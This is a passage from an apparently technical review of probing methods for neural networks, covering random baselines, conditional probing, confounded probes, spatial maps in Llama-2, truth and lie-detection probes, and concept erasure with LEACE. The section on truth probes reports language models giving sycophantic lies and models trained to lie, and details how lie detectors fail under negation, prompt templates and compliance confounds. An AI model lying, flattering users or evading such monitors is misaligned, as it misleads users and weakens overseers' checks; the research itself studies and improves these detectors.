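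Wieting and Kiela also ran the ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues assembled. Random encoders did best on tasks that depend on which words are present. When the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it was right 97.1% of the time with a random projection of the word vectors, 93.5% with InferSent and 79.9% with SkipThought. Training mattered more for word order. When the probe had to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped, it scored 69.4% with SkipThought and 62.9% with the best random encoder, although only 57.3% with InferSent.

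These results measure what the encoder adds to trained word vectors, so they don't show that a wholly untrained network would do as well.

### Test sets that reward memorising

If a probe can solve most of a test by recognising words, a random network will score well on it. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) looked for this problem in 17 data sets. They counted a test item as solvable by exact memorisation if it also appeared in the training data with only one label. They found that such items made up 98% of the test set for parts of speech in OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, and 87–90% in data sets for names and short phrases.

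Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the biased items from the test sets and compared BERT and its successor RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions. On OntoNotes parts of speech, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from about 97% to 82% on trained BERT and from about 62% to 17% on random BERT. The random networks lost a larger share of their accuracy in 11 of the 17 data sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test sets largely explain why trained and random networks had seemed so similar, and that simple probes can distinguish them once the biased items are removed.

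The first half of this conclusion is too strong. Trained BERT was already about 35 points ahead before they removed anything, and the filter widened that gap. The near-ties that Voita and Titov had found with ELMo came from a milder baseline, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

The filter may also remove more items than described. Ray Choudhury and Kalra count 97% of items in the Penn Treebank, another standard collection, as solvable by memorisation. Yet Zhang and Bowman got only 89.9% right there by giving each word its most common tag, which should solve every such item. The filter may therefore have removed ambiguous words too, whenever the correct tag had appeared with the word in training. Memorised tags would then always be wrong on the remaining items, and this selection would almost guarantee that a random network does badly on them.

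Some tasks didn't fit the pattern. For relations between two nouns, only 3% of the items could be memorised, and trained BERT scored far higher than random BERT with or without them. On the task of deciding whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked, a linear probe scored 64.5% with trained BERT and 63.1% with random BERT, even after filtering. Its input was the average of the two words' vectors, so it could only add up a separate score for each word, not compare the two. The gap was wider with an MLP probe, which scored 86.7% with trained BERT and 80.1% with random BERT.

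### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the network's score can also mislead. A layer might encode only what the baseline lacks, and it would then score below the baseline despite adding something new. *Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline vector, $h$ the activations and $[B; h]$ the two joined end to end, the gain is

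$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]),$$

where $\mathrm{Perf}$ is a probe's score on new data and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the activations.

For example, suppose blocks of equal mass slide down a ramp, and the target is a block's kinetic energy at the bottom. This equals the energy from its starting height, plus the energy of an initial push, minus the loss to friction. Suppose the three vary independently and account for 90%, 4% and 6% of the target's variance. The baseline is the first frame of the video, from which a linear probe can read the height but not the push. Three possible layers then give these values of $R^2$:

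| What the layer stores | Layer alone | Layer minus baseline | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from height and from the push | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Energy from height | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy from the push | 0.04 | −0.86 | 0.04 |

A single frame already gives a score of 0.90, so the raw score of 0.94 is weaker evidence than it seems that the network has computed the energy. The layer that stores only the push has a raw score close to zero, yet it adds exactly as much to what the frame provides.

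With the best possible probes, the conditional gain can't be negative, because a probe can always give the activations zero weight. Simple subtraction can give a negative result even with these probes.

Conditional probing helped with a comparison that Hewitt and Liang had left open, between the two layers of ELMo above its word vectors. With subtraction, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more about parts of speech than the word vectors did, and the second gave 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The first layer's lead halved, so part of it had come from information that was already in the word vectors and was harder to read from the second layer than from the first. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part unavailable from the word vectors persists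 much deeper. For names and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

### Comparing a generator with its own estimate

Diffusion models generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, the model's output gives an estimate of the finished result. Some studies of video generators found physical properties easier to read from the activations than from the inputs or outputs, and one concluded that the models encode more about physics than their outputs show.

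Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for the same thing in models that turn a text prompt into human movement. Ghorbani could compute the physics of the finished motion and of every intermediate estimate exactly from the joint positions. The main data came from 250 prompts and consisted of 6,000 motions from two versions of the model MDM and 3,000 from MotionDiffuse. Ghorbani also used a separate set of prompts for jumps.

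A model computes its estimate from its activations and its other inputs, so a probe on the activations can beat a readout of the estimate just because the same information is easier to use in the activations. Ghorbani therefore used the estimate as the baseline for conditional probing. The table gives $R^2$ for the 50-step version of MDM, a fifth of the way through its steps. Balance measures how far the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, lies inside or outside the area supported by the feet. The fall rate is the downward acceleration during a jump.

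| Readout | Balance | Fall rate of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity computed from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on a layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

The top two rows show the usual comparison, in which the layer seems well ahead on both quantities. The tuned readouts could be linear or nonlinear, whichever did better on validation data. When predicting balance, the tuned readout of the estimate scored higher than the layer, and adding the layer did not improve the prediction. To check that the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani hid an artificial signal in the activations that raised a linear readout's $R^2$ by only 0.005, and the method detected it.

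The fall rate was an exception. Adding the layer raised $R^2$ by 0.077, a third of the lead in the usual comparison. The gain shrank to 0.043 by 40% of the way through and was below 0.02 by 60%. The gain from adding the layer was 0.076 in the other version of MDM but only 0.025 in MotionDiffuse, where it disappeared in one of two repeat fits.

A gain in $R^2$ is worth more when the baseline leaves little unexplained. If predictors output a normal distribution and can choose its width, the usable information that the layer adds is

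$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1 - R^2_B}{1 - R^2_{B,h}}$$

bits, where $R^2_B$ is the score with the baseline alone and $R^2_{B,h}$ the score with both. The gain for the fall rate comes to 0.09 bits. For the sliding block, a gain of only 0.04 comes to 0.37 bits, because it removes two fifths of the variance that the baseline had left.

Ghorbani's result for balance depends on the readouts tried. The estimate's readout also received physical quantities computed from the estimate, and without them it only matched the layer's readout on MDM. Including these quantities is fair when the question is whether the layer contains information missing from the estimate, since anyone with the estimate can compute them. But a stronger readout of the activations could still outperform the estimate's readout.

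### Randomising one property at a time

A randomly initialised network differs from a trained one in every weight, so a gap between their probe scores doesn't show which change mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Spiridonov and colleagues went further by giving random layers one property of the trained weights at a time.

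The image networks were convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same filters to each small patch of its input in turn, so the probe reconstructed one patch at a time. The random version of each layer received the same patches as the trained one. In 10 of 13 trained networks, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than the random ones. The average difference in $R^2$ ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a version of ResNet18. As in Zhang and Bowman's results on neighbouring words, random weights often preserve the input well, and training can make a layer discard some of it.

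To separate the causes, the researchers wrote each weight matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns of $V$ are the input directions the layer responds to, the columns of $U$ are the corresponding output directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ set the strength of each response. A control network can therefore combine trained directions with random strengths, or random directions with trained strengths. Another control copied how often each unit is active, and a further one copied the scale and shift that batch normalisation applies to each channel.

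| Property copied from the trained layer | Effect on reconstruction across networks | Average change in $R^2$ in ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions ($U$ and $V$) | Better in 11 of 13 | +0.035 |
| Strengths ($\Sigma$) | Worse in 13 of 13 | −0.021 |
| How often each unit is active | Worse in 13 of 13 | −0.022 |
| Batch normalisation | Worse in 9 of 10 | −0.019 |
| Everything | Worse in 10 of 13 | −0.003 |

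For ResNet50, the controls show that training makes changes that nearly cancel, so a comparison with an ordinary random network would suggest that training had changed almost nothing. One plausible reading is that training aligns the filters with directions in which the input varies a lot, but also makes the layer respond strongly to fewer of these directions and leaves more units inactive.

No single property explained the gap in every network. Copying how often units are active removed 87% of the squared gap in AlexNet and 79% in SqueezeNet, while copying the directions removed 77% in MobileNetV2. In four of the nine networks trained on ImageNet, every control removed less than half of the squared gap. The researchers scored up to eight candidate controls per network, so a successful control only suggests a possible explanation.

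Randomising one layer also leaves the earlier layers trained. Average reconstruction in one network was 0.124 lower when its training task had 100 classes instead of 10, and the difference was almost the same, 0.123, with random layers. The difference therefore came from the patches that the earlier layers supplied.

### When the baseline is unfair

Raw inputs often have far more dimensions than activations. With 2,000 video clips of 16 frames, each 64 × 64 pixels, a probe on the pixels has 65,536 weights, while a probe on a layer might have 512. The pixel probe can easily overfit, even if the target is an exact weighted sum of pixels, so the layer's probe may score higher only because it needs fewer examples. It helps to tune the regularization penalty separately for each probe, or to reduce the pixels to 512 numbers, provided the reduction keeps the information relevant to the target.

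With enough examples, the larger vector can score higher instead. In Wieting and Kiela's test of sorting questions by type, InferSent's vectors of 4,096 numbers reached 90.8%, and pooled word vectors of 300 numbers reached 81.5%. When the researchers randomly projected the word vectors to 4,096 dimensions, the score rose to 88.8%, and InferSent's lead shrank from 9.3 points to 2.0. The projection needs a nonlinear step to help, such as taking the maximum over words. Simply averaging the projected vectors gives a linear probe nothing that it couldn't already compute from the average of the original vectors. Wieting and Kiela recommend that baselines use the same number of dimensions, the same word vectors and the same classifier as the network under study.

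The amount of training data can reverse a comparison too. In Ghorbani's study, the balance computed directly from the estimate is a single number, so fitting it takes little data. With 25 training prompts, it had an $R^2$ of 0.783, against 0.617 for the tuned readout of a layer. With about 200 prompts, the layer's readout had 0.863 and the balance 0.784. In conditional probing, adding hundreds of activations to a good baseline can also lower the score on new data. Ghorbani's readout could therefore use the estimate alone when that scored better on validation data.

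A baseline can also discard the information it is meant to test for. One study of video generators had found that a linear probe couldn't tell possible events from impossible ones using the compressed video that the generator Wan 2.1 works with. Ghorbani reproduced this result by averaging the compressed video over time and space, which removes most traces of an object vanishing or jumping elsewhere. Keeping the frames separate didn't help a linear probe much. But when Ghorbani gave the probe the absolute size of the change between frames in each region of the picture, it picked the possible video from a matched pair 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The input therefore contained the information, and one fixed nonlinear step put it in a form a linear probe could use.

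## Does the probe read the variable or something correlated with it?

A probe can predict its target from a correlated variable even when it does far better on a trained network than on an untrained one. The standard example is part of speech. Most English words belong mainly to one category, so looking up each word's usual tag is about 90% accurate, and a probe could match that on a layer that stores only each word's identity.

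One remedy is to choose data in which the two variables are uncorrelated. "Run", "love" and "walk" are nouns in some sentences and verbs in others. If a researcher trains and tests the probe only on such words, with each word a noun in half its occurrences and a verb in the other half, the word alone doesn't predict the category, and a probe on a layer that stores only the current word scores 50%. Balancing the data for one correlated variable can still leave another. If the layer also stores the neighbouring words, the probe could use them to do well, the possibility that Kunz and Kuhlmann raised for BERT.

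### Predicting the activations instead

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of the regression. An ordinary probe predicts one variable from the activations. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from several candidate variables at once, as neuroscientists often do with brain recordings. Let $F$ be the full set of variables and $F \setminus A$ the same set without group $A$. The researchers fit a ridge regression on each set and compare the shares of variance that the two leave unexplained:

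$$\text{contribution of } A = \left(1 - R^2_{F \setminus A}\right) - \left(1 - R^2_{F}\right).$$

If a layer stores only word identity, removing grammatical category from the full set of variables should not reduce the variance explained, because word identity already explains whatever the category could. Conditional probing also controls for a rival variable, but it measures how much the activations improve the prediction of one target. The encoding probe compares several variables by the share of the layer's variance that each explains beyond the others.

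Shen and colleagues applied it to BERT and to three versions of the speech network wav2vec2: the original, one trained further to transcribe speech, and one to identify speakers. The inputs came from 100 hours of audiobooks. The variables included pitch and other acoustic measurements, the speech sound at each moment, the speaker, a 100-number fastText vector for each word, and a group of syntactic features.

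An ordinary linear probe on the best layer of the original speech network identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, both averaged over classes. Yet the speaker contributed less to the activations than the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements did. In the version trained to identify speakers, the upper layers contained almost only speaker identity, but an ordinary probe could still predict speech sounds from them with some success. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much a variable contributes to a layer's activations.

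For grammar, words contributed more than syntax in BERT and in both speech networks tested, but removing the syntactic features also made the predictions worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks encode syntactic information beyond what words alone explain. They may be right, but the experiment leaves two other explanations. The syntactic features include each word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives as part of its input, so they could help predict BERT's activations even if BERT encoded no syntax. The fastText vectors are also an imperfect substitute for word identity. A linear classifier correctly predicted parts of speech from them only 62.8% of the time, far below the accuracy of a lookup table. A part-of-speech label can therefore add information about the word that the regression couldn't get from the vector.

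The size of each group also affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 numbers, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution in the original speech network. With 10 numbers, they kept 29%. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of one variable across networks more than rankings of different variables.

### Maps of the world in language models

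Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through the Llama-2 language models. They used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations at the last token of each name or headline. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Target | Names | R², linear probe | R², MLP probe | Error, ordinary split | Error, whole block held out |
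|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Deaths of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Release of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
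| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

MLP probes did barely better than linear ones, and sometimes worse, so whatever information the probes use is available in linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that this information need not be a map. The model might have one feature for "is in France", another for "is in Japan" and so on. A linear probe could then give each feature a weight equal to the country's average latitude, and would predict that latitude for every town in the country. The model would represent only which country a town is in, and the probe would have learned the countries' latitudes from its labels.

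Such a probe could score very well. Suppose places are spread evenly over a rectangular map divided into a 4 × 4 grid of equal regions. A probe that uses only the region, and always predicts its centre, has an error variance of 1/16 of the total variance for each coordinate, so its $R^2$ is 15/16, or about 0.94. Real places are less evenly spread, but the example shows that an $R^2$ of 0.91 is compatible with quite coarse information about location.

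Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. If the model had only separate country features, the feature for the missing country would be zero throughout training, and ridge regression would give it no weight. The probe would then put all of that country's places at one default position. The last two columns of the table show the error, which is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the right name's predicted position is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

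The error for held-out countries more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

The test rules out unrelated country features as the whole explanation, but Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that it doesn't rule out features for larger regions. If Norway is held out, the probe can learn a weight for a "Scandinavian" feature from Sweden and Denmark and use it to put Norwegian towns in roughly the right place. A stricter test would compare places only with others in the same held-out country, for example by checking whether the probe puts Bergen west of Oslo. Country and region features can't distinguish the two cities, because both are in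 Norway. The closest result to such a test is for New York City, where the error for a held-out borough was 0.433, not much better than guessing.

Leaving out a century or a decade hardly changed the error for dates. This is a weaker test than leaving out a country, because most missing periods have neighbours on both sides. A feature for "Renaissance" would cover parts of several centuries, and headlines from one year mention many of the same politicians as headlines from the next.

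A latitude probe might also be adding up separate directions for the latitudes of cities and of lakes. To check, the researchers left out one kind of name at a time. The average error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the network encodes most of the spatial information in the same way for different kinds of place. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.149 to 0.271.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

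Researchers have also trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, hoping to detect when a language model states something it has the information to recognise as false. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction in the activations that separates the statements in each pair. The probe is trained so that its probabilities for the two statements add up to 1 and neither is close to ½. A probe that reads truth meets these conditions, but so does a probe that reads any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has.

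Azaria and Mitchell trained probes with labels instead, on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Each probe did fairly well on a subject left out of its training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt these probes on a 60-layer Llama model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies in percent on scientific facts.

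| Layer | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training that included other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half the negated statements were true, so the probes in the third column did worse than guessing, but better than the 18% or so expected from a probe that ignored the word "not". Such a probe would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the ordinary version. The training data for the probes in the last column included the ordinary version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general. The probes had three hidden layers, so these numbers don't apply directly to linear probes.

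In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replied using linear probes and simpler statements. They suggest that a model may represent both truth and "close association", such as the link between Paris and France. The two agree in affirmative statements but disagree in negated ones. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France are closely associated.

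Reading a correlated variable can explain why a probe does worse than guessing. Suppose a layer stores truth and association as +1 or −1 along two separate directions, with association at twice the scale. The two always match on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those could use either to predict the label. A penalty on large weights makes each direction's share of the score proportional to the square of its scale, so association supplies four fifths of the score and truth one fifth. On negated statements the two parts have opposite signs and the larger one sets the sign of the score, so the probe gets every statement wrong even though the layer stores truth perfectly. Training on both kinds of statement removes the problem, because only truth predicts the label on both.

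Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were over 95% accurate at classifying statements about the English meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The training data contained nothing about Spanish, so the probes can't have relied on vocabulary or topic.

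Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were reading how likely the text was. The log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95 for Spanish translations and −0.89 for negated translations. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that stated no facts. These probes did well on the ordinary translations but worse than guessing on some data sets where true statements were less likely, so likelihood can't explain why the truth probes worked on a wider range of data sets. However, the statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark say they can't separate truth from "commonly believed".

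Later studies traced the negation problem to particular layers. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models use two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated ones, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning the probes nearly always scored false statements above true ones, but in the middle layers the same kind of probe worked on both. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction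 explained the larger share in later layers.

This is a good explanation for probes on early layers, but it doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last nine layers of their model. Their probes, statements and model were all different, so any of these could be the cause.

### New topics, new prompts and new kinds of lie

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well across logical transformations and to question answering. But good transfer between topics can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small language model's honest and false answers about history perfectly separated honest from false answers about geography and science. However, every prompt for a false answer used the same template, which proposed a game of fiction, while every prompt for an honest answer was a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges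 that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

Poulis and colleagues kept the topic fixed and made the statements harder to check. Probes trained on whether a city is in a country did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training on lists of two cities didn't help; the AUROC on lists of five was 0.57. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the answer. The harder statements were also longer, which the researchers say could explain part of the effect. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city also changed the probe's direction almost completely in many layers.

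*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on the other types transferred better to these lies in the base model, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.62 in the chat model.

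The probes also scored about 0.55 on a data set in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labeled true statements in this data set as lies because such statements go against what the user expects. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0 with these labels, so a low score is not evidence that the probe fails to read truth.

A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single data set fails to find it. The result doesn't establish this, because the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie. If sycophantic lies and false facts had separate directions, a linear probe could add the two together, as a latitude probe could add up country features. Ying and colleagues also suggest that general directions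 may be combinations of specific ones. Leaving one kind of lie out of training at a time, then testing the probe on it, would test the conclusion more directly.

They also found that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly. For probe weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

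The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the probes' weights. The second probe was trained on the same kind of data as the test set and is nearly perfect there, so the first probe's scores can correlate strongly with its scores only if the first probe is also accurate. The measure is useful for comparing probes, but its high $R^2$ is little evidence of how the model organises truth.

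*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for correlated variables. The researchers had three language models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says, even if it fitted the character.

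In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. Three more tests each reversed the usual correlation between truth and another variable: how likely the answer is, whether it agrees with a character's private belief, and whether it follows instructions. In the last of these, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight earlier linear probes and for the researchers' own.

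| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
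| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes scored at least 0.86 on the first test, but fell below 0.5 when only the false answer followed instructions. Much of what they detected was evidently compliance. The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, where the true answer was both unlikely and noncompliant, so its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. Its result for belief is more informative because the probe's training data contained no characters with false beliefs. The earlier probes failed in similar ways on two Gemma models, often more severely, while the new one never scored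 below 0.9 on the two tests with characters.

Other recent results count against relying on these probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the inserted responses stated no answer, so there was no lie to detect. The probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions. *Did you lie* (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie, with evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie.

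*The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026) notes that a near-perfect probe can fall below chance in a new setting. It also describes a lie-detection competition with ten held-out data sets, where one track let entrants use the models' activations. The winner of that track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. As of late 2026, linear probes can detect many kinds of falsehood that resemble their training data, but no study has shown a truth probe that works on every kind of lie.

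### What each test leaves open

Balancing the data controls only for the variables that the researcher thought to balance. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' reversed tests. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, so it must also have been relying on something that none of the three tests had isolated.

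Holding out whole categories from training rules out a probe that relies on a separate feature for each category, but not one that relies on a feature several categories share. The result also depends on how the researcher defines the categories. For example, a probe that passes when Norway is held out might fail when all of Scandinavia is held out.

A probe can transfer to a new setting because the correlated variable transferred too, as the prompt template may have done in *Rift*. It can also fail to transfer even though the network represents the target, as with the layer that stored association at twice the scale of truth. The same ambiguity arises when researchers move a probe for a physical quantity to a new kind of scene. A score well below chance is more useful than one near chance, because it means the probe is reading something whose relation to the target has reversed. The researcher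 can then look for what else reversed between the two data sets.

Removing a suspected confound from the activations works poorly when it is strongly correlated with the target. Suppose the correlation is 0.95, and the researcher regresses the activations on the confound and subtracts the predicted values. A linear probe for the target then has an $R^2$ of 0 if the layer stored only the confound. If the layer stored the target perfectly, the subtraction also removes most of the target, and the best possible $R^2$ is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 0.10. Noise or a slightly inaccurate measurement of the confound can easily hide a difference that small. With new data in which the target and the confound are independent, probes on the same two layers would have $R^2$ values of 0 and 1.

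## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe may read exactly the variable the researcher intended even though the network doesn't use it. To investigate this, researchers can train a network on a task where the variable can't help and see whether a probe still finds it, or change a trained network's activations and see whether its output changes.

### A property with no use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran the first kind of experiment. They trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One network trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which were 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help the network classify them. A second network trained on an equally large sample in which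 tense varied. The researchers then froze both networks and trained MLP probes to predict the tense of new sentences. They repeated the procedure for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for whether the object was.

The table gives probe accuracy in percent for networks that average their activations over the words of a sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
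|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all the pairs, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense had varied during training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

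Some present-tense sentences probably remained among the past-tense pairs, because the parser used to select them agreed with the probing data's tense labels on only 89% of sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem by using strings of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. A c was inserted into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected the c well above chance, though less reliably in smaller networks. Training apparently puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information that the task doesn't require.

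A network can also fail to use information it needs. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but gets new examples right only much later. In one task, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained a linear probe for the answer on the last hidden layer and compared it with the network's own final layer, which is also linear. If the probe does better on new examples, the activations contain information that the final layer could use but doesn't. They found that the activations improved gradually before the network's test accuracy jumped, while the final layer was still biased towards the training examples.

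### Removing what a probe reads

If a finished network uses a variable, removing the variable from its activations should make the output worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way to do this called iterative nullspace projection. For a yes-or-no property it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, which gives a weight vector $w$.
2. Subtract from every activation vector its component along $w$:

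$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

3. Train a new probe on $h'$, and repeat until no probe does better than always giving the most common answer.

After step 2, $w^\top h'$ is zero for every input, so the first probe can no longer predict the property. Other directions may still partly predict it, so the procedure has to repeat.

An example adapted from *LEACE* (2023) shows how much this can remove. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a$ and $a + z$, where $z$ is the property to remove. $a$ and $z$ are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The last column shows the result of LEACE, a method that removes $z$ in a single step.

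| $a$ | $z$ | Activations | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

A probe with weights (−1, 1) reads $z$ perfectly. With that direction projected out, a linear probe still reaches an $R^2$ of 0.2, because higher values along the one remaining direction go with $z = 1$. A second projection removes that direction too, so every activation becomes zero and the layer also loses $a$, which had nothing to do with $z$.

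LEACE is based on a theorem that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activations. Equal means are enough when the loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are. A probe's average loss on a class is then at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. A linear probe's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class mean, so if all the classes share one mean, the probe can do no better than making that one prediction for every input.

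The method makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that gives all classes the same mean:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $W$ rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With only two classes, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

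$$r(h) = h - \frac{w^\top (h-\mu)}{w^\top c}\, c, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} c,$$

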